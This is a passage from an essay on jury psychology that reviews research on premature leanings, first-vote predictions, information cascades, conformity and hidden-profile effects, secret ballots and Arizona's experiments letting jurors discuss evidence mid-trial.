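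Strong evidence can still change her mind. If, after the plaintiff's first item, the defence produces evidence that should divide the odds by ten, and she weakens it in the same proportion, it divides them by only 7.5. She ends at 21% rather than the correct 17%, but still switches to the defence's side. Her new leaning may then distort how she takes in later evidence, this time in the defence's favour. In the study of brand choices, when new information reversed people's preference, they began to distort information in favour of the brand they now preferred.

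The factor of 1.5 is only an illustration. Miller, DeKay and colleagues (2013), in *Assessing the sensitivity of information distortion to four potential influences*, cite average distortions of 0.43 to 1.37 points on a nine-point scale. The lowest was among people choosing between real wines, and the highest was among salespeople choosing between imaginary restaurants. These scores don't translate directly into odds, but they suggest that distortion is modest on any one item, so it should matter most in close cases.

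### Does saying it aloud harden it?

The Eighth Circuit thought that once a juror had told the others her opinion, she would stick to it out of embarrassment. Miller and colleagues tested part of this by having 223 people choose between risky options. Some had to answer questions about each new item and say which option they preferred so far, while the others were asked nothing until their final choice. The questions made no significant difference to what people chose. Two earlier studies, on winter coats and beach resorts, had found the same. These results also make it less likely that repeatedly questioning mock jurors creates the effect researchers want to measure. In the brand study, people formed a preference and distorted information in its favour even when they had no choice to make and had told nobody what they preferred.

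So a leaning does not have to be spoken to affect how a juror reads the evidence. But the court was concerned that jurors would be embarrassed to back down in front of their colleagues, and Miller's participants had no colleagues present when they entered their answers into a computer.

Experiments on accountability come a little closer, although having to explain a decision later is different from having already announced one. People who expect to answer for their decisions might take more care or become more defensive. *Predecisional Distortion of Information by Auditors and Salespersons* reports that making professionals accountable for their decisions reduced distortion somewhat among salespeople and not at all among auditors. Carbone asked some of his mock jurors to justify their decisions, which made no difference.

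To test the court's claim properly, researchers would need to randomly assign mock jurors to either announce their leaning to the group or write it down privately, then present strong evidence against each juror's leaning and see whose views shifted. None of these experiments did this. The court may be right that stating a leaning publicly turns it into a commitment, but the evidence here gives more reason to worry about leanings that jurors keep to themselves.

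### Can instructions help?

The simplest remedy is to warn jurors. Before reading any evidence, Carlson and Russo's participants watched a 20-minute video that Wisconsin courts show to prospective jurors. It told them not to reach "hasty opinions or conclusions". Most of them still showed some distortion. Since they all saw the video, we can't tell from this experiment whether the warning reduced distortion. It was also an awkward test of the warning, because the researchers asked participants after every item of evidence which way they were leaning.

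Carlson and Russo suggested a stronger instruction that tells jurors to avoid even a slight leaning until they have heard everything. They cited unpublished evidence that people can avoid or at least greatly reduce distortion once they know about it. Carbone, however, had some mock jurors play devil's advocate as they considered each item, but this did not help. DeKay reports that distortion persists even when people earn money for being accurate.

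The distortion did disappear when participants studied detailed descriptions of each option's features before they began to choose. DeKay suggests that people who have already decided how much a feature is worth have less room to adjust that value later. Jurors can't rate the evidence before the trial, but a judge could explain beforehand how to assess an eyewitness or an expert, which might work in a similar way.

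Another remedy is to instruct jurors on the law before they hear the evidence. Under the story model, a juror who learns the law only at the end has to fit a finished story to legal categories she has just heard. She may have paid little attention to whether a driver could have stopped in time, because she did not know it would matter. If she learned the law first, she would know what to listen for. But this could also backfire, because knowing exactly which verdicts are possible could make it easier for her to lean towards one.

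Pre-instruction could also protect a verdict without reducing distortion. Suppose the juror who ended at 57% was hearing a criminal case, and 57% was her estimate of the chance that the defendant was guilty. If she understands that the prosecution must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, she will acquit, even though she has misread the defence evidence. An instruction at the end could do the same, but by then she might have spent the whole trial expecting the defendant to prove his innocence.

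Experiments such as those by Kassin and Wrightsman (1979), Smith (1991) and ForsterLee, Horowitz and Bourgeois (1993) compare mock jurors who hear the law before the evidence with those who hear it only at the end. If jurors who hear the law first convict less often, they may be reading the evidence more fairly, or they may just be requiring stronger evidence to convict. Researchers can't tell which from verdicts alone. They would also have to collect the jurors' ratings of each piece of evidence and compare them with ratings from people who have no leaning.

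An instruction can't help jurors who don't understand it, whenever they hear it. According to the review *Jury Decision Making*, jurors generally understand judges' instructions poorly, and scores below 50% on comprehension tests are not uncommon. A juror who misunderstands the burden of proof at the start may listen to the whole trial with the wrong rule in mind, so pre-instruction should work best when the judge explains the law in plain language and repeats it at the end.

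## How well do jurors' first votes predict the verdict, and what does that prove?

An early leaning that changes how a juror reads the evidence hurts one of the parties only if it affects the verdict. The first vote is the first count of jurors' positions during deliberation, whether they write them down, raise their hands or say them aloud. The side with more jurors at that point nearly always wins, but this does not necessarily show that early leanings usually affect the verdict, or that jurors settle most cases before discussing them.

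### Kalven and Zeisel's finding

Courts rarely let researchers listen to real deliberations, so for *The American Jury*, Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel interviewed jurors from 225 trials afterwards and worked out how each jury had split at its first vote. According to Devine and colleagues' review *Jury Decision Making*, the side with the majority at the first vote won more than 90% of the time. Kalven and Zeisel concluded that deliberation is like developing a photograph: "it brings out the picture, but the outcome is pre-determined".

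They also looked at hung juries, which can't agree on a verdict. A jury rarely hung if its first vote was lopsided. Even when only one or two jurors held out at the end, more had usually agreed with them at the start. *The Hung Jury* (Hans, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues, 2003) warns that this result rests on very few hung juries.

In 1972 the US Supreme Court allowed states to convict people without a unanimous jury, a ruling it has since overturned. Justices on both sides cited the book. Justice Douglas, dissenting, pointed to the one case in ten in which the minority persuades the majority. Under a majority rule, jurors can stop talking once they have enough votes, so the minority might never get the chance to change their minds.

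Marla Sandys and Ronald Dillehay tested the finding in a 1995 study by interviewing former jurors by telephone. They too found that the first majority usually won, but also that jurors had typically discussed the case for a while before they voted, which Kalven and Zeisel's conclusion does not account for.

### First votes in four criminal courts

The four-city felony study mentioned earlier is much larger. The National Center for State Courts ran it in Los Angeles, Phoenix, the Bronx and Washington, D.C., in 2000 and 2001, mainly to find out why juries hang. It covered only trials in which the death penalty was not at stake. After each trial, court staff gave questionnaires to the jurors, the judge and the lawyers. Questionnaires were completed by 3,497 jurors from 382 trials, a response rate of 92%. Waters and Hans analysed the 367 trials with enough data.

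Jurors said when they first began to lean toward one side: 9% during the opening statements and another 53% while witnesses were testifying, most of them during the prosecution's case. So about six in ten had a premature leaning before the closing arguments. Only 20% first leaned during deliberation.

Many of these leanings did not last. Jurors changed their minds most often in deliberation (24% of jurors) and during the prosecution's evidence (18%).

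Even so, the first vote was a good guide to the outcome. When a large majority, such as eight or more of twelve jurors, first voted to convict, 89% of juries convicted, and when a large majority first voted to acquit, 87% acquitted. Of the juries that were closely split at first, 80% moved towards conviction or acquittal by the final vote, but the first vote did little to predict which.

Hans and colleagues report the same study in a form that can be compared directly with Kalven and Zeisel's results. Of 160 juries with a strong majority at the first vote, the majority won in 144 (90%), the minority won in 14, and two juries hung.

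The first vote can predict verdicts this well even though a quarter of jurors change their minds in deliberation, because jurors who switch to the majority side don't change which side wins. If a jury starts at nine to three and ends with a unanimous verdict for the larger side, a quarter of its members have switched, but the verdict is still the one most jurors favoured at the start.

### Jurors who would have decided differently alone

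Jurors can also agree on a verdict that some of them would not have chosen alone. The questionnaire asked jurors what they would have decided as "a one-person jury". Many trials involved several charges, so Waters and Hans compared these answers with the jury's decision in three ways. On the strictest comparison, 38% of juries included at least one juror who would have decided differently alone. The figure was 46% when they used the verdict on the first charge and 54% when they used the jury's final vote.

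The article's abstract says that over a third of jurors disagreed with their jury, but this seems to confuse jurors with juries. On the strictest comparison, 351 of the 3,497 jurors disagreed, or about 10%. Of these, 269 went along with the others and 82 held out and hung their juries.

The question was also ambiguous. Some jurors may have reported what they thought before the others persuaded them, while others may have said what they would have done if free to ignore the judge's instructions. A juror who thinks a drug law is unjust might vote to convict because the law requires it, not because other jurors pressured her, and then write that she would have acquitted. Consistent with this, the dissenters rated both the law and the legally correct outcome as less fair than other jurors did.

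If jurors who lean early become stubborn, we would expect them to dissent from their juries more often. In the four courts combined, jurors who began to lean early were as likely to dissent as those who began later. In the Bronx, dissenters had begun to lean later than other jurors. This is some evidence against the idea that early leaners stop listening, although we would also see this pattern if they were good at persuading the others.

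Dissent was more common on juries that voted early. On a scale from 1 (a first vote at the start of deliberation) to 6 (only at the very end), the average was 2.5 for holdouts, 2.8 for dissenters who went along and 3.1 for everyone else. Dissenters also reported secret ballots more often, at 53% of holdouts and 47% of those who went along, compared with 37% of other jurors. Both associations remained after Waters and Hans accounted for jurors' views of the evidence and the law.

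This does not show that voting early causes dissent. An early vote might harden disagreements by making jurors defend a position before discussing it. But jurors who can already tell that they disagree may call a vote to find out where everyone stands, and make it secret to avoid a row. Waters and Hans think both explanations are possible.

### How groups magnify a small tilt

Psychologists relate first votes to verdicts using social decision schemes, which James Davis introduced in 1973. A scheme gives the probability of each verdict for each possible initial split among the jurors. "The majority wins" is a simple scheme, and "convict if at least two-thirds favour conviction, otherwise acquit" is another.

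Researchers can also estimate a scheme from what juries do. *Jury Decision Making* pools the results for about 1,660 six-person juries. Most of the studies used mock juries, which let researchers record each juror's opinion before discussion. The table below shows the outcomes for each initial split, in rounded percentages.

| Jurors for conviction and for acquittal at the start | Convicted | Acquitted | Hung |
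|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 0 | 98% | 0% | 2% |
| 5 and 1 | 83% | 3% | 14% |
| 4 and 2 | 45% | 20% | 35% |
| 3 and 3 | 15% | 52% | 33% |
| 2 and 4 | 3% | 79% | 17% |
| 1 and 5 | 1% | 92% | 7% |
| 0 and 6 | 0% | 98% | 2% |

The size of the majority matters a great deal. A single juror who favours acquittal almost never persuades the other five, but two who favour it persuade the other four in a fifth of cases and hang the jury in another third.

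The familiar figure of 90% also depends on whether hung juries are counted. The majority won in 70% of the 1,066 juries in this pool that began with a majority but were not unanimous. The minority won in 8% and the rest hung. Leaving out the hung juries raises the majority's share to 89%. Mock juries hang more often than real ones, partly because researchers often limit how long they can deliberate, so the 70% figure probably understates how often majorities win in court.

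A majority rule can turn a small tilt among individuals into a large one in the group. Suppose that eleven jurors decide independently, that each has a 50% chance of favouring the plaintiff, and that the side with more votes wins. The plaintiff will win half the time. If each juror's chance rises to 60%, the plaintiff will win about 75% of the time, because it is now quite unlikely that six or more of the eleven will favour the defendant. At 70%, the plaintiff will win about 92% of the time. (The same arithmetic lies behind the Condorcet jury theorem, a classic result on when groups judge better than individuals.)

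No juror in this example has persuaded another, so premature opinions could have a large effect on verdicts even if jurors kept them to themselves. If hearing the plaintiff's witnesses first makes each juror slightly more likely to favour her, the jury as a whole may become much more likely to do so. But the calculation is the same if the extra ten percentage points come from a reliable witness. A lopsided first vote shows that something has influenced the jurors in the same direction, and usually that will be the evidence itself.

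Unlike the jury in the example, criminal juries usually have twelve members and must be unanimous, which changes the figures. If each of twelve jurors independently has a 60% chance of favouring conviction, they will all favour it at the first vote only about 0.2% of the time, so some jurors nearly always have to change their votes to reach a verdict. The verdict then depends on how they change them, which the table describes.

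Applying the table to six independent jurors gives a smaller effect than the simple majority rule. If each juror has a 50% chance of favouring conviction, the jury will convict 25% of the time, acquit 50% of the time and otherwise hang. If each juror's chance rises to 60%, the jury will convict 39% of the time and acquit 36% of the time. The ten-point rise in each juror's chance raises the conviction rate by fourteen points, compared with twenty-five points for the plaintiff in the first example.

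Jurors' opinions are also not independent. They hear the same witnesses and may share the same prejudices, and if they talk during breaks their opinions will probably become more alike. If they always agreed, a 60% chance for each juror would remain a 60% chance for the jury.

### Do juries favour acquittal?

In the table, four jurors who favour acquittal win 79% of the time, but four who favour conviction win only 45% of the time, and evenly split juries acquit far more often than they convict. Psychologists call this the leniency effect. In 1988 Robert MacCoun and Norbert Kerr combined twelve studies and found that initial two-thirds majorities won 94% of the time when they favoured acquittal and 67% of the time when they favoured conviction. The 67% is an average of results that ranged from 0% to 100% between studies.

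The standard of proof probably explains much of this. In a criminal trial, someone arguing for acquittal only has to raise a reasonable doubt, while someone arguing for conviction has to remove every such doubt. Devine and colleagues estimate from the pooled results that a twelve-person jury will probably convict if ten or more members favour conviction at the start and probably acquit if seven or fewer do. With eight or nine, the result is close to a toss-up.

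A leniency effect in real trials would give defendants some protection. The prosecution presents its evidence first, so early leanings may often favour conviction, and deliberation would then tend to push the other way. But the evidence for this effect from real juries is much weaker. Half of Kalven and Zeisel's ten evenly split juries convicted, as did 71% of the twenty-four in Sandys and Dillehay's study. Both figures are far above the 15% for evenly split juries in the table.

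Waters and Hans's comparison of first and final votes in the four courts also showed no leniency effect. Large majorities for conviction won 89% of the time, and large majorities for acquittal won 87% of the time. The count by Hans and colleagues does show a hint of one, since minorities overturned 12% of strong majorities for conviction but only 4% of those for acquittal. However, those percentages represent eleven juries and three juries, so the difference could be due to chance.

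The pattern is clearer among individual jurors who disagreed with their juries. Of the 167 who would have acquitted when most of the jury wanted to convict, 35% held out and hung the jury, compared with only 12.5% of the 184 in the opposite position. So real jurors who favour acquittal do seem more willing to hold out, but this usually leads to a hung jury rather than an acquittal, and the prosecution can then try the case again.

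The difference between mock and real juries may arise partly because no possibly dangerous person goes free when a mock jury acquits. Another possible reason is that researchers tend to choose evenly balanced cases, while prosecutors can drop their weakest cases before trial. An evenly split jury in a real court may therefore have heard stronger evidence of guilt than one in a laboratory.

### What first votes can and can't show

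Kalven and Zeisel's finding has held up well, at least for juries that start with a large majority, but their interpretation of it has not. The finding gives even less support to the claim that premature opinions decide cases.

Jurors cast their first vote after they have heard all the witnesses, both closing arguments and the judge's instructions, so that vote is not a premature opinion. Suppose one juror decided the defendant was guilty during the opening statements, while another kept an open mind until the judge had finished speaking. If both vote to convict at the start of deliberation, their first votes are identical. First votes would predict the verdict just as well if every juror had waited like the second one.

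Many first votes also come after a good deal of discussion. Hans and colleagues report that in the four courts, only about two in ten jurors said their jury voted right at the start of deliberation. About four in ten said it first voted early on, and about four in ten said it first voted in the middle of deliberation or later. By then the jurors had heard each other's views and may have corrected each other's mistakes. A majority at that stage could be the result of deliberation, so even if it predicts the verdict, that doesn't show that deliberation is unimportant.

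Like an early leaning, a first vote can match the verdict because the same evidence produced both. Waters and Hans report that jurors in the four courts were more likely to vote guilty on the first ballot when the case against the defendant was stronger. This was true whether the researchers used the jurors' ratings of the evidence or the judge's.

Some influences on the first vote also disappear by the final vote. Using the same data, Stephen Garvey and colleagues found in *Juror First Votes in Criminal Trials* (2004) that Black jurors in Washington, D.C., were less likely than white jurors to vote guilty on the first ballot when a defendant from a minority group faced drug charges. The difference was gone by the final vote. The jurors may have persuaded each other, or some may have given in, but either way the first vote had not determined the result.

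Experiments with mock juries give other reasons to doubt that deliberation merely reveals a settled outcome. In a 1984 study, Garold Stasser and colleagues set up juries with a two-thirds majority and, in some, had two members of the majority argue for the other side. Jurors changed their minds in response to the number of arguments they heard for each verdict, not the number of people who had favoured it at the start. Majorities may therefore win mainly because more people usually think of more arguments, in which case a first vote predicts the verdict because it predicts how the discussion will go.

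*Jury Decision Making* describes several other studies in which the initial split and what jurors said in deliberation together predicted verdicts better than the initial split alone. In one, mock juries considered three charges. What jurors said mattered most on the first charge, and the sizes of the two sides seemed to matter more after that. Kerr found in 1981 that the first juror to switch sides predicted the verdict even better than the first vote did.

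The figures for real juries also depend on jurors' memories, because nobody recorded the first votes at the time. In the four-court study, jurors from the same jury sometimes disagreed about the numbers. Hindsight may make first votes look like better predictors than they are.

None of this shows that premature opinions are harmless. About six in ten jurors in the four courts were leaning before the closing arguments. If those leanings distorted how they heard the later witnesses, their first votes would reflect the distortion, and the majority would usually carry it into the verdict. First votes are evidence of how majorities affect verdicts, but not of whether early leanings distorted what jurors heard. The four-court questionnaire can't settle that either, because it recorded when jurors began to lean but not in which direction.

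First votes can also hide the kind of influence that courts fear most. If a jury discusses the case for an hour before its first vote, a juror who arrived with her mind made up may already have persuaded several others. The vote will then show a comfortable majority for her side, but not that she persuaded most of them.

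## How could a few early speakers move the rest of a jury?

A juror who enters deliberation with her mind made up has only one vote, so she can change the verdict only by changing other jurors' votes. This could happen in three ways. The others may treat her opinion as evidence, because she heard the same trial and presumably has her reasons. They may privately disagree but go along with her to avoid standing alone. Or the jury may spend its time on the facts that support her view and never discuss the rest.

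Richardson and colleagues (2025) note that a strong consensus, or a single high-status person, can change what people privately believe as well as what they say in public. People sometimes go along because agreement and status are signs of accuracy, and sometimes because they want to fit in. A secret ballot may therefore help a juror who is afraid to disagree, but it won't help one who sincerely believes the others are right, or one who has never heard the crucial fact.

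### Treating another juror's vote as evidence

Copying other people can be reasonable and still lead a group to the wrong decision. In an information cascade, people decide one after another, see what earlier people chose, and reach a point where it makes sense to copy those choices whatever they privately think.

Suppose jurors state their verdicts in turn, and each juror's private leaning independently has a 60% chance of being right. The first two jurors will both be right 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6) and both wrong 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4), so they will agree 52% of the time. When they agree, they will be wrong about 31% of the time (0.16 / 0.52).

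Suppose the first two jurors have said "guilty" and the third leans towards acquittal. Her opinion is as good as either of theirs, so it cancels out one of them and leaves one in favour of guilt. There is still a 60% chance that the first two are right, so she should follow them if she wants to reach the correct verdict. The fourth juror can work out that she would have said "guilty" whatever she thought, so he learns nothing from her vote. He is in the same position as she was, and so is everyone after him, which means that all twelve jurors can vote "guilty" on the judgement of the first two.

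A juror who copies earlier votes is more likely to be right, but the group becomes less accurate because her vote no longer adds her own opinion to the total. If eleven jurors who would each be right 60% of the time on their own vote without seeing each other's votes, the majority will be right about 75% of the time. If they vote in turn and reason as above, relying on their own leaning whenever the count is tied, the majority will be right only about 69% of the time. The last juror to vote will also be right 69% of the time, compared with 60% if she had ignored everyone else.

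Experiments show the same pattern. In a laboratory test reported in *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision Making*, participants took turns saying which of two answers was correct. Majorities were wrong more often when participants could see how many earlier people had chosen each answer, although this information made individual votes more accurate. In a second experiment, larger online groups eventually recovered from early mistakes on easy questions if enough people voted, but showed no tendency to recover on difficult ones.

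A jury has only twelve members, and many cases that go to trial are difficult, so it may not recover either. But unlike these participants, jurors have all heard the same witnesses, so their opinions are not independent, and a juror learns less from another's vote than the example assumes. Jurors can also ask each other for reasons. If a juror says "guilty, because of the fingerprints", the others can consider the fingerprints instead of just counting her vote. Stasser and colleagues' mock jurors responded to arguments in this way, rather than to the number of people on each side. Cascades should therefore be most likely when jurors go round the table giving verdicts without reasons.

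*Experimental Study of Strategic Voting* ran paired experiments in which participants voted either simultaneously or in sequence, and found that they behaved significantly differently in the two conditions. Some voting theory predicts that order should make no difference. If a guilty verdict must be unanimous, a juror's vote decides whether the defendant is convicted only when all the others vote to convict. A perfectly strategic juror would therefore vote as though they had all done so, whether or not she could see their votes. Given the experimental results, this theory does not give us much reason to ignore the order in which jurors speak.

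### Going along to avoid standing alone

In Solomon Asch's classic conformity experiments in the 1950s, students said aloud which of three lines was the same length as another, after several people secretly working for Asch had all given the same wrong answer. About a third of the students' answers matched the wrong one, although people who did the task alone almost never made a mistake. The students conformed much less when they could write their answers down privately, which suggests that many knew the right answer but did not want to say it.

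Asch also varied the number of people who answered before the student. Students almost never followed one person who gave the wrong answer, but the pressure to conform became strong when three people gave it. The pressure fell sharply if even one other person gave the right answer. So a single outspoken juror probably can't do much through conformity alone, but she can if the next two speakers agree with her.

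These were judgements about lines, where everyone could see the right answer. A trial is more ambiguous, so it's harder to tell whether a juror who follows the others is giving in or has been persuaded. *Group-Decision Making With Balanced Procedures* (Boyer-Kassem and Imbert, 2024) defines conformity as publicly adopting the group's apparent view without privately endorsing it, and argues that the risk arises whenever juries, hiring committees and expert panels vote aloud one by one. By this definition, many of the 269 jurors in the four-city felony study who went along with their juries may have been conforming.

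To test whether speaking early gives a juror more influence, researchers have to keep the jurors' opinions the same and change only who speaks first. James Davis, who introduced social decision schemes, did this with colleagues in mock-jury experiments in 1988 and 1989. They held nonbinding straw polls and controlled the order in which members stated their verdicts. In a jury split three to three, for instance, the first three speakers might all vote to convict, so the fourth would hear a majority that doesn't exist in the whole group. Davis and colleagues found that the speaking order could change how later speakers voted.

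In these experiments the split among the jurors is the same whoever speaks first, so the strength of the evidence can't explain the difference, though it can in studies of real juries. But the experiments don't separate cascades from conformity. The fourth speaker may agree with the first three because she thinks three people are unlikely to be wrong, or because she doesn't want to be the first to disagree. Speaking order can also make less difference when one side is much larger, because that side will probably win whoever starts.

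### Facts that never come up

An early opinion can also change a verdict by affecting what the jury talks about. Psychologists study this with the hidden-profile task, which Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced in 1985. Researchers give each member of a group only part of the information, so that each member's share favours the wrong option even though the full information favours the right one.

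*Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* gives an example with three people judging a suspect. All three know the same two incriminating facts, and each also knows one exonerating fact that the others don't, so they all lean towards guilt. They will unanimously reach the wrong verdict if they only compare opinions, but if they share everything they know, they will find that the exonerating facts outnumber the incriminating ones by three to two.

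*Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, a study of how groups make decisions, cites a meta-analysis of 65 hidden-profile studies by Lu and colleagues. Groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when the information was divided among members than when every member had all of it. The comparison measures the harm from dividing the information, but not how much of that harm comes from members stating their preferences early.

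One reason groups fail is that the facts everyone knows come up more often. Suppose any juror who remembers a fact has a one in five chance of mentioning it. A fact that all twelve remember then has a 93% chance of coming up, compared with 20% for a fact that only one remembers. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* points out that people are also more likely to repeat a fact that others know. A second reason, according to Rothmund and colleagues (2011), is that even when members mention enough of the unshared facts, the group gives those facts little weight and instead negotiates between the preferences people arrived with.

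Hearing other members' preferences at the start may lead a group to worse decisions. Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt tested this in *Knowing others' preferences degrades the quality of group decisions* (2010). In three of their four experiments, they gave some participants invented information about what the other members of their group preferred, and gave the remaining participants none. Participants without this information were more likely to find the right answer. Those who received it paid less attention to the facts the group exchanged, which statistically accounted for their worse decisions.

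Because the preferences were invented, they could not have contained useful information about the right answer, and the researchers could decide who received them. This makes the experiments much better evidence of cause and effect than a comparison of real juries that voted early with those that voted late. The researchers also found the effect in real groups choosing between candidates. According to the British Psychological Society's Research Digest, groups that began by sharing their preferences were far less successful at pooling the information they needed.

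Jurors all sit through the same trial, but after two weeks of testimony they will remember different parts of it, and one may have noticed a time on a receipt that the others missed. They also have different background knowledge, such as how long it takes to change a tyre. A jury therefore faces a weak version of a hidden profile. Nobody deliberately hides a third of the evidence from each juror, so stating preferences early probably has a smaller effect than in experiments designed to produce it. The effect should be largest in long trials with many exhibits, where no juror can remember everything.

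Keeping preferences quiet would not remove the problem. Faulmüller, Kerschreiter and colleagues report in *Beyond group-level explanations for the failure of groups to solve hidden profiles* that people tend to stick to a mistaken first preference even without any harmful group process, because they judge new information by whether it fits that preference. Jurors show a similar distortion during a trial. A juror who leans towards guilt may hear about the receipt from another juror and decide that the shop's clock was probably wrong.

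### Does it help to start with the evidence?

In *Inside the Jury* (1983), Reid Hastie, Steven Penrod and Nancy Pennington distinguished two styles of deliberation. A verdict-driven jury votes early, and its members then cite evidence to support their side. An evidence-driven jury first tries to agree on what happened and votes late, sometimes only to confirm what its members have already settled. The verdict-driven style exposes jurors to all three kinds of influence at once, because they learn how everyone else voted, find out whether they are outnumbered, and have a reason to bring up only the facts that help their side.

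Both styles are common. The law firm Proskauer, in a summary of the research for trial lawyers, says up to 50% of juries are verdict-driven. Juries that do not have to be unanimous are more likely to deliberate this way, and jurors usually wait longer to vote after a long trial. Mojzisch told the BPS Research Digest that 90% of group discussions start with an exchange of preferences. Juries may do this less often, since only about two in ten jurors in the four felony courts said their jury voted right at the start, though jurors can make their views obvious without a vote.

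We can't measure the benefit of waiting by comparing juries that vote early with those that vote late, because the cases and jurors differ. If juries that vote late reach better verdicts, this may be because they heard longer trials or had more patient members. An obvious remedy is for the trial judge to tell jurors to discuss the evidence before they vote. The model civil instruction for federal courts in the Ninth Circuit, which Proskauer reproduces, tells jurors to decide the case only after they have considered all the evidence and "discussed it fully with the other jurors". But it doesn't tell them to put off voting, so a jury could take a show of hands in the first minute without disobeying it.

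The experiments by Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt are the best evidence that delay would help, but they support delaying any statement of preference, not just the vote. A jury that postpones its ballot for an hour loses most of the benefit if three members begin by saying "he obviously did it".

Takada and Murata's *Accentuation of bias in jury decision-making* (2014) is evidence on the other side. They gave 66 three-person mock juries the same prosecution evidence, either in the order the events happened or in a different order. Earlier studies had found that individuals are more likely to convict when the evidence follows the order of events, which makes it easier to follow as a story. Deliberation made this difference larger, because majorities tended to win. This happened whether or not the juries were evidence-driven.

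These results are compatible. Delay can help when some jurors know things that others don't, because a fuller discussion brings those things out. In Takada and Murata's experiment, the order of the evidence had already influenced many of the jurors in the same direction, and no juror had extra information that would correct it. Discussing the evidence first will probably do little to help a jury like that. Three-person juries are also a hard test, since a member who disagrees with the other two has no ally.

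### Does it help to vote in secret?

In *The effects of jury size and polling method*, Kerr and MacCoun (1985) had 612 students deliberate over armed robbery cases in mock juries of three, six or twelve. Some juries voted by secret written ballot and others by a show of hands. When the case was close, juries of the usual sizes were less likely to hang if they voted in secret, as Kerr and MacCoun had predicted. If conformity were the main problem, we would expect secret ballots to produce more hung juries, because outnumbered jurors would find it easier to hold out than in a show of hands.

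A likely explanation is that jurors find it harder to change their minds after raising their hands in front of everyone. In *Winebrenner*, the Eighth Circuit feared the same effect in jurors who declared an opinion before the end of the trial. Kerr and MacCoun's result gives some support to the court's view that a public statement can turn a leaning into a commitment. The support is only indirect, because they compared ways of voting during deliberation, and a jury can also hang for reasons other than embarrassment.

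Fewer hung juries need not mean better verdicts. A juror who changes her secret vote may have been persuaded, or she may be tired and glad that nobody will know she gave in. The link between secret ballots and dissent in the four felony courts also doesn't show that secrecy helps dissenters, since dissent may lead juries to vote secretly.

A written ballot, even a signed one, also prevents anyone from starting a cascade by voting first, because everyone votes before hearing the result. *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision Making* cites recent experiments in which groups became more accurate when members first voted independently and then revised their votes after seeing the others'. Voting in turn, with no independent vote beforehand, made groups less accurate.

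The two remedies therefore conflict. An early ballot records what jurors think before they influence each other, but announcing the count reveals their preferences before they have exchanged facts. A late ballot avoids that, but by then the discussion may have made their opinions more alike. Jurors could get much of the benefit of both by privately writing down a verdict at the start and voting again after going through the evidence. Writing it down might make them more stubborn, though Miller and colleagues found that having to state a preference to a computer did not change people's later choices.

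### When early disagreement helps

So far, the early speakers have mostly agreed. If they disagree, an early statement may help, because the others have to work out who is right. In the cascade example, the first two jurors disagree 48% of the time, and the third then has to rely on her own judgement. In Asch's experiments, one person giving the right answer was enough for most of the others to give it too.

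In a 1969 study of minority influence, Serge Moscovici and colleagues had two members of a group of six insist that blue slides were green. The other members also answered green a small share of the time, but almost never when the two were inconsistent. Disagreement can also improve decisions. In 2006 Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found that groups solved hidden profiles better when their members began with different preferences, even if none of them preferred the right option. This finding is consistent with the harm done by hearing preferences early, if people stop listening mainly because they think the matter is nearly settled.

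The best evidence on dissent from real juries concerns death penalty cases. Sundby's *War and Peace in the Jury Room* (2010) used the Capital Jury Project's interviews with 152 jurors from 37 California cases. Only 8% of these juries were unanimous on their first vote about punishment. The table combines the California results with those from 53 cases in South Carolina.

| First votes for death, out of twelve | Death sentence | Life sentence | Hung jury |
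|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 | 35 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| 0 to 7 | 2 | 37 | 0 |

No group of three or fewer opponents prevented a death sentence once nine jurors had voted for one. With four or more opponents, the jury could decide either way. Sundby concludes that turning a real jury around takes about four people like the hero of *Twelve Angry Men*, the 1957 film in which one juror persuades the other eleven. In two of the California cases, the jurors who favoured life won even after the count for death rose to nine or ten partway through deliberation. Juries that moved from a majority for death to a life sentence needed seven ballots on average, compared with four for juries that began with a majority for life.

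The jurors said that majorities facing a smaller group of holdouts first consolidated their own position, then isolated the holdouts and tried to show them where their reasoning had gone wrong. When the holdouts changed their votes, often in great distress, the others comforted them. One juror said, "These people were converted." According to Proskauer's summary, minority jurors tend to change their votes only when they are convinced. Some of Sundby's holdouts may have been convinced, but his account of isolation and distress suggests that pressure also influenced their votes.

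The power of four dissenters depends on the kind of case. In South Carolina, the defendant gets a life sentence if the jury can't agree, so four jurors who favour life can win without persuading anyone. Sundby's figures for California imply that four of the five life sentences in the middle row came from South Carolina. Dissenters who favoured death had no such advantage. In California, every jury that began with a majority for life ended with a life sentence, while those that began with a majority for death imposed death 79% of the time.

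Sundby's counts of first votes, like others, do not show which jurors had committed themselves early. But they suggest that a few early speakers are most dangerous when they all favour the same verdict, because a juror who disagrees may then keep quiet and never find out that three others agree with her. She would learn from a written ballot that she has allies, though not who they are.

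## Does discussing the evidence before the end of the trial change the verdict?

If jurors can talk during breaks, early speakers can influence the others well before deliberation. A juror who says on the second day that the plaintiff is lying gives the others an opinion to copy or resist while half the witnesses have yet to testify. Researchers can't choose who speaks early in a real jury room, but they can randomly choose which juries have permission to talk. Two teams did this in Arizona after the 1995 reform and found that permission to talk made no detectable difference to who won. An experiment with mock juries found a large difference, but it favoured the evidence jurors heard after their discussion rather than before it.

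### The first Arizona experiment

From June 1997 to January 1998, courts in four Arizona counties randomly assigned civil juries to one of two instructions. Judges told some juries that they could discuss the evidence in the jury room when everyone was present, and told the others to wait until deliberation. *Speaking rights* (Hannaford-Agor, Hans and Munsterman, 2002) reports results for 161 of these trials, about 80% of all civil jury trials in the state during that period. Of these juries, 85 had permission to talk and 76 did not. The jurors, judges, lawyers and litigants filled in questionnaires at the end.

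The judge in each trial rated how far the evidence favoured either side. The jury's verdict matched the judge's rating in 82% of the trials where jurors were allowed to talk about the evidence early and 86% of the trials where they weren't. This difference could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true differences that fit the data) runs from 15 percentage points less agreement when jurors were allowed to talk to 7 points more. The experiment therefore rules out a very large loss of agreement, but not a moderate one.

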